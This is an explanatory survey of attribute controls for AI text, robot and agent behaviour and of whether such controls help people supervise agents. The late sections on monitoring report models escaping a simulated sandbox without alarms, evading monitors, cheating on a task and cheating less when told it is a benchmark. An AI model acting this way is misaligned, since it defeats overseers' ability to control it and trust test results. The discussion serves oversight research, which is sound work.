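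The controls seem to handle missing values most easily when they fall between familiar ones, at least when only one attribute is varied at a time. AlignDiff produced intermediate speeds and torso heights that were missing from its training data, whereas Guan and colleagues' methods often failed for values within an attribute's range but near its ends. AlignDiff's 0-to-1 scale stops at the strongest example in the dataset, so users can't ask for anything stronger.

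When a combination of attributes is missing from the training data, it's hard to tell from the data whether the robot can perform it. Clips of soft, fast walking may be missing because nobody recorded any or because the robot can't walk that way. A large steering error on a missing combination therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to generalise.

For text, *C3TG* (2025) describes a way to handle conflicting requests. Users can choose from 17 attributes, and a classifier for each chosen attribute adjusts the probabilities of the next word. The method then revises the text repeatedly to improve a total that combines the classifiers' scores with penalties for conflicts. This may find a decent compromise, but users would probably also want to know when their requests can't all be met.

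### Leaving combinations out on purpose

Researchers usually test new combinations of attributes by leaving some out of training and requesting them afterwards. Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, did this with news articles and restaurant reviews. They used a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences, to turn attribute labels into varied commands such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic". Other commands also specified a length.

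For each test, the researchers chose one topic, such as sports, and removed the length from every training command about that topic. The training data still included commands for short business articles and for sports articles of unspecified length. After training, they asked the model for sports articles of a particular length. They repeated this for every topic, and did the same with the five sentiment levels in the reviews.

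The study compared two ways of using the commands. The simpler one trained GPT-2 to continue from the command. The other, FUDGE, trained a classifier to read a command and the text so far and estimate the probability that they fit together. It then multiplied the probability of each possible next word by the classifier's estimate. For example, "market" might have a 20% chance of coming next and "match" a 10% chance. If the classifier gave them 0.1 and 0.9 for a sports command, the products would be 0.02 and 0.09, so "match" would become the likelier word.

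The table shows how often the text had both the right length and the right topic or sentiment.

| Dataset | Method | All combinations in training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Continue from the command | 61.2% | 59.3% |
| News | FUDGE | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Reviews | Continue from the command | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| Reviews | FUDGE | 64.0% | 4.6% |

FUDGE was far more accurate on familiar combinations of topic and length than on new ones. In the reviews, its accuracy was close to the 4% expected by chance with five sentiments and five lengths. Its news articles also became much less natural. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, rose from 12 to 57. One likely reason is that the classifier gave unreliable estimates for commands unlike those in its training data, and those estimates still guided the generator.

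The simpler method's success is less impressive than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues withheld only the length labels. The model was still trained on sports articles of every length, so it only had to connect a familiar kind of text to a new command.

### Keeping the attributes apart

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, ran a stricter test on everyday conversations. They combined six emotions with four dialogue acts, such as asking a question or giving information. Of the 24 combinations, 18 appeared in training and six only in the test.

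CTRL, the control-code method from 2019, produced the right dialogue act 43.2% of the time for combinations in its training data but only 33.5% for new ones. Its accuracy on emotion fell less, from 71.3% to 67.3%. A standard dialogue model with no control matched the requested act 27.8% of the time on the new combinations, so CTRL's codes added little there.

The team's own method, DCG, fell by just 0.11 percentage points on acts and 0.41 on emotion. It passes the words for all the attributes through one shared network, which turns them into *prompt vectors*, lists of numbers that go in front of the conversation. DCG also adds a loss to keep the attributes apart:

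loss = −log [P(reply | right combination) / sum of P(reply | each combination)]

The sum covers the right combination and a set of wrong ones. Suppose a happy question has a probability of 0.03 when the user requests one, and 0.01 under each of two wrong requests. The fraction is 0.03 / 0.05, or 0.6, and the loss is 0.51. If all three probabilities were equal, the loss would be 1.10. The model can therefore reduce its loss by making the reply depend on the whole request. Without this term, DCG's accuracy on emotion for new combinations fell from 70.7% to 60.4%.

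A rival method joined separately trained prompts, but its vectors for the 24 combinations nearly collapsed into four groups, one for each dialogue act. The emotion, which came first in the prompt, had little effect.

DCG's small drop also suggests that the six withheld combinations weren't much harder than the others, so CTRL's larger drop probably came from the combinations being new. But DCG was less accurate than CTRL on acts for familiar combinations, at about 39.1%, so part of its advantage is that its accuracy had less room to fall.

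### Harder ways to split the data

Results like these depend heavily on which combinations the researchers leave out. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, built a test called CompMCTG from four collections of reviews with between eight and 40 combinations each. They split each collection in three ways. The easiest split leaves out one combination at a time. A harder one leaves out half, chosen so that pairs of values common in training are rare in the test. The hardest keeps only as many combinations as are needed for each value, such as "negative" or "past tense", to appear at least once.

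The table shows the average accuracy across attributes. The last three columns cover only new combinations.

| Method | Nothing left out | One left out | Half left out | Fewest in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 79.1% | 75.1% | 70.0% | 65.9% |
| DCG | 79.9% | 76.7% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| Distribution Lens | 85.5% | 55.6% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| ChatGPT with five examples | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.8% | 49.5% |

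DCG beat CTRL when only one combination was missing but did worse on the harder splits, even though it was designed for recombination. Random splits can hide such weaknesses. In one collection of restaurant reviews, both methods lost almost no accuracy when a random half of the combinations was missing, but CTRL lost 5.7% of its accuracy and DCG 2.0% when the missing half was chosen to be difficult.

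Distribution Lens, which learns each attribute from separate data and then looks for where they overlap, was the most accurate method on familiar combinations and fell the furthest. A high score on familiar requests is therefore a poor guide to new ones. (The ChatGPT results come from a model that is now obsolete, and it received examples in its prompt instead of training.)

Zhong and colleagues also tried to make models practise recombination during training. Their method, Meta-MCTG, draws one batch of examples and calculates how an ordinary training step would change the model. It applies this change to a temporary copy and tests the copy on a second batch, which recombines the attribute values of the first. If the first batch has positive sports texts in the past tense and negative film texts in the present tense, the second might have positive film texts in the past tense. The loss adds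 the two results:

total loss = loss(θ, first batch) + λ × loss(θ − α × gradient, second batch)

Here θ are the parameters that encode the request, the gradient is computed on the first batch, α is the size of the trial step, and λ is the weight on the second batch. The program then updates the original model to reduce the total. This favours changes that help with the first batch without worsening performance on its recombinations.

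Meta-MCTG improved accuracy on new combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons, but the median gain was only 0.57 percentage points and the largest was 3.64. It can't help with the hardest split, where the training data contains too few combinations to build the second batch the method needs.

### Tests on newer models

In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) tested language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on CompMCTG's restaurant reviews, which have four attributes: sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. Training covered 39 of the 40 attribute combinations, and they then requested the remaining one.

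In Bing and Shao's system, one network turns each training review into a *code* of 128 numbers, and the language model learns to write from that code. After training, there is no review to encode, so the system needs another way to get a code for the user's request. Bing and Shao trained a small network to predict the average code for each combination, then used it to predict the code for the missing combination.

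With this method, Llama-3.2-1B got 76.1% of the attributes right for the new combination, Qwen-2.5-1.5B got 64.2%, and the small GPT-2 got 55.2%, compared with 42.5% by chance. These figures are averages over four attributes, so the share of reviews with all four right would be much lower. If the errors were independent, a model with 76.1% accuracy on each attribute would get all four right about a third of the time.

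A more obvious method failed. Classifiers predict the four attributes from each code, so a program can search for a code whose predicted attributes match the request. The search found such codes, but the resulting text scored only 41% to 47%, close to chance, even for familiar combinations. An AI judge rated none of 20 samples as a fluent review.

The search had gone outside the range of codes that the language model had learned to use. On a scale adjusted for normal variation, the codes it found were 3.3 to 3.7 units from the centre of that range, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 units for the predicted averages. Adding a penalty for codes too far from the centre raised accuracy to 57.4% with GPT-2 and 52.8% with Llama. A request can therefore fail even when the model's own classifiers indicate success.

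How the user expresses a request also affects accuracy. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports that one image generator was right for 98.4% of new combinations when given explicit attribute values, 65.6% when given descriptions in words, and 47.3% when those descriptions were incomplete. Words lose information, since many different sizes all become "large". This favours numerical settings, although another generator, trained with a discrete objective, was right for only 39.5% of new combinations when given the same explicit values.

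Developers can also reduce the number of unseen combinations by training on more of them. Castillo and colleagues labelled short stretches of their training text with up to 100 of 844 features, so Mancelle was trained on a very wide variety of combinations. They also spliced documents together, which made the surrounding text less reliable for predicting what came next, so using the labels helped the model more.

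Users can request a concept that isn't among the 844 by describing it in a sentence. A small network converts the description into a mix of existing features. For concepts left out of the network's training, the mix had a similarity of 0.41 to one calculated from examples of the concept, where 1 would be a perfect match. Picking the features with the most similar descriptions scored 0.03. Each steering test used only one concept, so the tests don't measure how well Mancelle handles new combinations.

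### Adding separately learned changes

Developers don't need examples of every combination of attributes if they can learn a change for each attribute separately and add the changes together. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tried this on diffusion language models, which start with masked or scrambled text and refine all of it over many steps instead of writing one word after another.

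The team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that turns a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For sentiment, they compared the features' average activity in positive and negative film reviews and chose the 20 that best indicated a positive review. They did the same for sports against business news and for formal against informal writing, so no example had to be a positive, formal sports article.

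To steer toward two attributes, the program adds both changes:

new feature = max(0, old feature + strength₁ × change₁ + strength₂ × change₂)

Suppose a feature averages 0.9 in positive reviews and 0.2 in negative ones. The change for sentiment is 0.7, so with a strength of 2 the program raises the feature by 1.4. If the topic uses different features, its change to this feature is 0 and doesn't affect the sentiment. If both attributes use the feature, their changes can partly cancel, as steering vectors can, but the attributes shared few features here. Using more than 20 features increased the overlap.

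Timing also mattered. In one model, MDLM, topic features completed half their growth after 2% of the steps, and sentiment features after 23%. The team's adaptive method pushes each attribute hardest while it is forming. The table shows its results. Control is a classifier's average confidence that the text had the requested attributes, and fluency is an AI judge's rating from 1 to 5.

| Model | Control: unsteered | Control: one attribute | Control: two or three | Fluency: unsteered | Fluency: one attribute | Fluency: two or three |
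|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34% | 89% | 78% | 2.32 | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| SEDD | 33% | 89% | 89% | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| LLaDA | 35% | 85% | 77% | 3.56 | 2.97 | 2.75 |
| DREAM | 31% | 99% | 96% | 3.75 | 2.21 | 1.34 |

Separately learned changes can work together, but DREAM shows why measuring control alone is not enough. Its text scored close to the bottom of the fluency scale when the classifier rated it almost certain to have every requested attribute. Simply asking DREAM for several attributes in the prompt gave much weaker control (54%) but far more readable text (3.41).

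Side effects were also large. In MDLM, untargeted attributes shifted by up to 33 percentage points with the adaptive method and up to 57 with a constant push. Zhou and colleagues note that some attributes naturally go together, such as positive sentiment and formality. The underlying models were also probably trained on plenty of cheerful sports writing, so the combinations were new only to the steering method.

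Other ways of combining separately learned attributes have had less success. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) reports mixed results for Llama and Mistral models controlling sentiment and topic together. Even the best of them controlled each attribute less well than models built for that attribute alone. Chang and colleagues' rewriting model, trained on requests for one change, had more side effects when asked for two.

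### When a request selects for luck

Some requests fail even though the training data contains many matching examples. Many conditioned policies learn by imitation. The developer records trajectories, labels each with its outcome, and trains the policy to predict the actions that came before the requested outcome. This works badly when the outcome depends partly on chance.

Suppose an agent can take a gamble that gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal chance, or a safe action that always gives 5. In the recordings, it chose each half the time. Every trajectory that earned 10 contains the gamble, so a policy asked for 10 will always gamble and earn 0 on average, while a policy asked for 5 will take the safe action and earn 5.

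Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that collecting more data doesn't solve this. More recordings add more lucky gambles to the examples that earned 10, while the unlucky ones remain under −10. They tested Decision Transformer, a well-known method of this kind, on a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048. Its best win rate was 57%, and going from 5% of the data to all five million steps didn't improve its performance.

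They also proved when this kind of imitation can reliably deliver a requested outcome. Given what the agent has seen and done, learning the final outcome must not change how likely its environment was to respond as it did. The gamble violates this condition because learning that the agent earned 10 reveals that it won.

Their remedy, ESPER, groups trajectories by what the agent did, regardless of how lucky it was. To keep luck out of the groups, it trains a network to predict what happens next and penalises groupings that help with this prediction. ESPER then labels each trajectory with its group's average outcome. In the example, every gamble gets the label 0 and every safe action gets 5, so a request for 5 selects the safe action and no example has the label 10. In the game 2048, ESPER reached a win rate of 81%, and users could set the win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. ESPER needs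 a reasonably good model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues tested it only on rewards, not on attributes such as softness.

For attributes, the danger from luck depends on what the scorer measures. The formality of a single reply depends only on its words, which the model chooses, so luck doesn't affect it. A raw human rating is less safe, because a humour score of 9 may mean that the joke was excellent or that the rater was generous. SteerLM replaces raw ratings with predicted ones, which helps for much the same reason that ESPER's averages do. Without some averaging, requests for the highest levels will tend to select the examples whose scores luck raised most.

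Scores for a whole conversation or a robot's movements are riskier because they can also depend on the other person or the floor. Paster and colleagues point out that standard simulated walking tasks have little or no randomness, so good results on them can hide this problem.

Caution is a particularly bad attribute to score by results. Suppose half the recorded drives are careful and half reckless, and 99% of the careful ones and 90% of the reckless ones end without an accident. Then 48% of the accident-free drives are reckless. A policy trained to imitate those drives would drive recklessly almost as often as the original drivers did, even though the user asked for no accidents. Scoring the driving itself, such as its speed and following distance, would avoid most of this problem.

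## Do the controls help a person supervise a running agent?

Suppose a warehouse manager sets a robot's caution to 0.8 at the start of a shift. The setting helps her supervise the robot only if she can see that caution is at 0.8, notices if the robot starts driving less carefully than that, can change the setting before the robot hits someone, and can rely on the robot to drive differently afterwards.

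Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that people can reliably reduce an AI system's risks only if they know enough about the situation and have enough power to affect it. For a robot's supervisor, that means knowing enough to see the setting and notice a departure, and having enough power to change the robot in time and rely on the change. They add that overseers must also want to prevent harm and be able to stay attentive, which is hard when watching a fleet of self-driving cars where nothing happens. They warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, that only seem to influence a system.

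ChatGPT's menu passes the first test because users can see what they chose, but they have to judge for themselves whether a reply is as warm as they asked. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. None of the steering experiments described so far compared how much harm people prevented with and without attribute controls.

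### A cook with adjustable habits

In the most relevant experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez (*Controllable Complementarity*, 2025) had people play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* with an AI partner. The two players are chefs who put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both get one point for each delivery, whichever chef makes it.

Their training method, Behavior Shaping, adds a personal reward for each of three habits: delivering dishes, putting onions in the pot and plating soup. Each habit has a weight, and the agent's total reward at each step is:

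reward = shared points + sum of (weight × number of times the agent did the habit)

At the start of each practice game, a program sets the policy's target by drawing each weight at random from a normal distribution centred on 0. If the weight on delivery is −1, an agent gets 1 − 1, or 0, for delivering a dish itself and 1 if its partner delivers it, so it does better by leaving deliveries to its partner. With a weight of 1, it gets 2 for delivering the dish itself. A weight of −1 on onions is a larger penalty, because an agent that fills a pot alone loses three points and gains only one from the delivery.

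After training, players can set a weight to −1, 0 or 1, labelled Discourage, Neutral and Encourage. The designers wrote the rewards by hand, so the experiment tests whether people benefit from such controls, not whether a scorer has learned what people mean by an attribute.

### Hidden controls, then visible ones

The first experiment hid the controls and left every weight at 0. Each of 59 people played 45-second rounds in five kitchen layouts, alternating between the new agent and one trained by ordinary self-play, in which the agent practises with copies of itself. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more dishes in four of the five layouts, and most players preferred it in the same four.

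Since nobody could change a setting, the improvement must have come from the training. An agent that practises with partners who avoid onions or rush to deliver is better prepared for a stranger's habits. The exception, the Forced Coordination layout, fits this explanation because one chef there does all three of the rewarded jobs, so changing the weights did little to vary how the two chefs worked together.

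In the second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the new agent. Players could set one version's habits before each round, with delivery and plating combined into a single control. Another version had random settings that players could see but not change, and the third had random settings that they couldn't see. Players tried each version three times in each of two layouts, rated it after every round, and then chose a partner for a final round.

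The ratings below are differences from those of the partner with hidden settings, on a 21-point scale, adjusted for the number of dishes delivered and other factors.

| Partner | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Settings chosen by the player | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Seeing the settings made the partner seem more predictable, but had no statistically significant effect on how effective or enjoyable it seemed. Choosing the settings made the partner seem more effective and more enjoyable. The gain in perceived effectiveness was about as large as the gain from delivering 1.2 more dishes. In every layout, players were most likely to choose the controllable partner for the last round.

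Players were less forgiving of a partner that seemed to disobey its settings when they had chosen those settings themselves. For each extra point of agreement that the partner "followed its behavior settings", players rated its effectiveness on average 0.73 points higher if they had chosen the settings and 0.55 points higher if the settings were fixed.

The players' choice of settings is harder to interpret. In three layouts they tended to encourage one habit and discourage the other, even though they earned a bonus for each dish and other settings did as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that players gave up some dishes to get a more predictable partner. This is plausible, but players had only three rounds per layout to try the nine combinations the two controls allow, so many may not have known which was best.

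### Is a happier user a better supervisor?

These results are weak evidence about supervision. Players could see the settings but couldn't change them during a round, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone could correct the agent in time. Nobody made the agent depart from its settings to see if players noticed. Players' ratings of how well it followed them were impressions that weren't compared with what the agent had done. McDonald and Gonzalez also adjust for the score instead of reporting whether players delivered more dishes when they had control.

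Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) tested settings for social media feeds in *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings* (unrelated to Bing and Shao's paper with the same main title). Viewers were more satisfied when the feed had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves. Users may therefore fail to report a faulty warmth setting, especially since warmth is hard to judge from a few replies.

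The placebo effect seems to have limits. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites evidence that people who feel a system is ignoring their feedback become more frustrated than people who had no way to give any. In *Overcooked*, players can easily see when a chef keeps carrying onions after they discouraged it, so a fake control would probably have done badly there.

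A control can also improve results by making people more willing to use a system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) asked people to predict students' test results, with a bonus for accuracy. Only 32% chose to use a statistical model's predictions when they couldn't change them, but 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. People with this option made more accurate predictions, mainly because more of them relied on the model. That helps when the model is good, but a supervisor's job also includes relying less on a model that performs badly.

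### The scorer as a monitor

An attribute scorer could do part of the monitoring by rating the agent's recent behaviour. A program then raises an alarm if the score is too far from the target. For example, if the manager asked for caution 0.8 and the alarm threshold is 0.2, she gets an alert when the robot's recent driving scores 0.5, because the gap is 0.3.

The longer the period the scorer averages over, the later the supervisor is alerted to a lasting change. Suppose an alarm sounds when the robot's average caution falls to 0.6, and its caution suddenly drops from 0.8 to 0.4. A 60-second average takes 30 seconds to trigger the alarm, while a 10-second average takes only five but also reacts to brief, harmless changes.

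Most runs go as requested, so even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of runs depart from the setting, and the monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 runs, it would catch 90 of the 100 that depart and raise 495 false alarms on the other 9,900. Only about 15% of its 585 alarms would be real. The MACHIAVELLI classifiers had the same problem.

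Catching more departures hardly helps, while reducing false alarms helps a great deal:

| Monitor | Alarms in 10,000 runs | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 585 | 15% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 595 | 17% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 189 | 48% |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the supervisor would spend about 98 hours on the first monitor's alarms, or 65 minutes for every real departure it catches. She may well stop checking. A second monitor with the same error rates could recheck the flagged runs, which would leave about 106 alarms, 77% of them real, but the pair would miss 19 of the 100 departures instead of 10. These figures assume that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but two scorers that learned from the same human judgments probably make many of the same ones.

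The longer a run lasts, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If the monitor checks a robot every minute and has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, an hour of good driving has a 95% chance of setting off at least one, assuming the errors are independent. A developer therefore needs to know whether a reported error rate is for a whole run or a single check.

The monitor raises many false alarms but still has some use. Only 10 of the 9,415 runs without an alarm depart from the setting, about one in 940, compared with one in 100 overall. A person can reasonably use the alarms to decide which runs to look at first, but because so many are false, they are a poor reason to shut an agent down automatically.

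### Reading and changing a trait with one vector

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are steering vectors that can be used to both monitor and control character traits. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a tendency to make things up, and harmful intent among the traits they cover.

To read a trait, a program measures how far the model's current activations *h* extend along the vector *v*. To change it, the program adds or subtracts a multiple of the same vector. If *v* has length 1, the reading after a push of size α is:

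(h + αv) · v = h · v + α

If the reading for sycophancy is 4 and the developer applies a push of −3, the reading at that layer falls to 1, even if *v* has nothing to do with sycophancy. The new reading therefore can't show that the change worked, so someone has to check the replies.

According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait to extract the matching activations automatically. Adding a trait therefore takes little work, but the vector for sycophancy starts from the description writer's idea of it, and users might draw the line between sycophancy and politeness somewhere else. AlignDiff's scorer instead learned from thousands of comparisons by crowd workers.

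Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) used a similar process to detect when a chatbot departs from its normal character. They worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and had it write instructions for playing them. Three open models then answered questions in each role, and another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether they were playing it. The "Assistant Axis" is the vector from the average role to a model's default character.

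The team tracked this reading through conversations of up to 15 turns with AI-simulated users. The models stayed close to their default character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. A supervisor could use such a reading to choose which conversations to check.

Drift is only a rough sign of harm, however. The further a model was from its default character on one turn, the more often it gave harmful answers on the next, but the correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The "angel" and "demon" characters were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

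To correct drift, Lu and colleagues use *activation capping*, which sets a minimum for the reading:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

τ is the minimum. If τ is 5, the formula raises a reading of 3 to 5 by adding 2v, and leaves a reading of 7 unchanged. On 1,100 prompts that used role-play to get harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of a 200-answer sample.

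Capping acts immediately, which no human supervisor could do for thousands of simultaneous conversations. The supervisor instead chooses the minimum in advance and checks whether it works. For that, they would need to know how often the reading gives false alarms. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticizes persona vectors and similar monitors of models during training for lacking a null test, which measures how much a reading moves when nothing relevant has changed. The paper is promoting a rival instrument, but the criticism is fair. Without a null test, nobody can estimate the false-alarm rate, which the base-rate example assumed to be 5%.

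### What the monitor doesn't watch

Attributes mostly describe an agent's manner, not its aims. An agent can be polite, brief and cautious while it copies a customer database to the wrong place. Some attributes are closer to aims, such as the deception and power-seeking labels in MACHIAVELLI, but those labels describe actions in a text game where the scene makes the wrongdoing fairly obvious. A capable agent might pursue a bad aim through steps that each look ordinary.

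The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence that evading monitors is getting easier for agents. Developers commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can do, while a monitor reviewed only their actions. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results for the weakest sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version without its safeguards. AISI still considers monitors useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires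 long reasoning.

Monitors also miss any property nobody thought to name. OpenAI had no goblin scorer when its models began mentioning goblins. A general measure of unusual behaviour, like the Assistant Axis, partly addresses this because it doesn't need a name for each problem. It can detect that something has changed but, as the angel and the demon show, not whether the change is bad. The supervisor could read a random sample of runs that set off no alarm and add an attribute whenever she finds a problem the existing ones missed.

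A third difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In one AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, 凤凰网科技 reports. This doesn't mean the model acted on the possibility, and there is still little evidence on how much behaviour changes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness influencing a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed.

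One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If something similar happens elsewhere, a developer who sees 7% cheating in tests could see nearly five times as much once the agent is in use.

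This is a reason to monitor agents during real work, because a scorer's threshold may be wrong if it was set using only well-behaved test runs. Monitoring activations could also help. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses activations instead of written responses to make its readings less sensitive to models behaving well only for a test. But a model's activations may also change when it detects a test, so this reduces the problem at best.

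### Who should set what?

In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), 78.9% of participants wanted some influence over a chatbot's system prompt. The most popular option, chosen by 20.2%, was to set preferences without writing a prompt from scratch. Others were wary of full control. One wasn't confident about how their changes would affect the quality of the output, and another worried about the safety of users with mental health problems.

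A sensible rule is to give control of each setting to the people who would suffer if it were wrong. A user who makes a chatbot too wordy wastes some of their own time and can turn it down again, so users should control verbosity. But if a warehouse worker makes a robot less cautious to finish early, somebody else may get hurt. The worker could reasonably ask for more caution, but shouldn't be able to go below a minimum that the employer or manufacturer sets. It's hard to think of a user who should have a setting that makes an agent deceive other people, except in fiction and games.

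The developer should be responsible for preventing warmth from making a model agree with false beliefs, which may harm a user who is upset and unlikely to notice. The user can then choose how warm the model is, as a matter of taste.

Minimums are easy to build. If the user requests caution 0.2 and the minimum is 0.5, the program sends 0.5 to the policy. The interface should also show 0.5. If it still shows 0.2, the user can't see how the agent is set, and the bottom half of the slider is one of the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues warn about.

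Users may not mind much if they can adjust an agent only within limits. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people's willingness to use the statistical model didn't depend on how much they could adjust it, and that people with limited adjustments did better in the long run than those with unlimited ones. Unfortunately, the first finding also means that a company could keep users happy with a slider that barely changes the agent's behavior.

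The person who uses an agent also may not be the person who supervises it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseers who correct individual outputs as they happen, developers who retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers who enforce rules. For attribute controls, the warehouse manager could adjust caution during a shift, the manufacturer could change the permitted range after studying many shifts, and a safety officer could check that both had followed the rules. People working under the robot's settings should not be able to turn off its alarms. Whoever changes a setting should leave a record that the others can see, so that when the robot drives too fast, they can tell whether it departed from its setting or somebody changed the setting.
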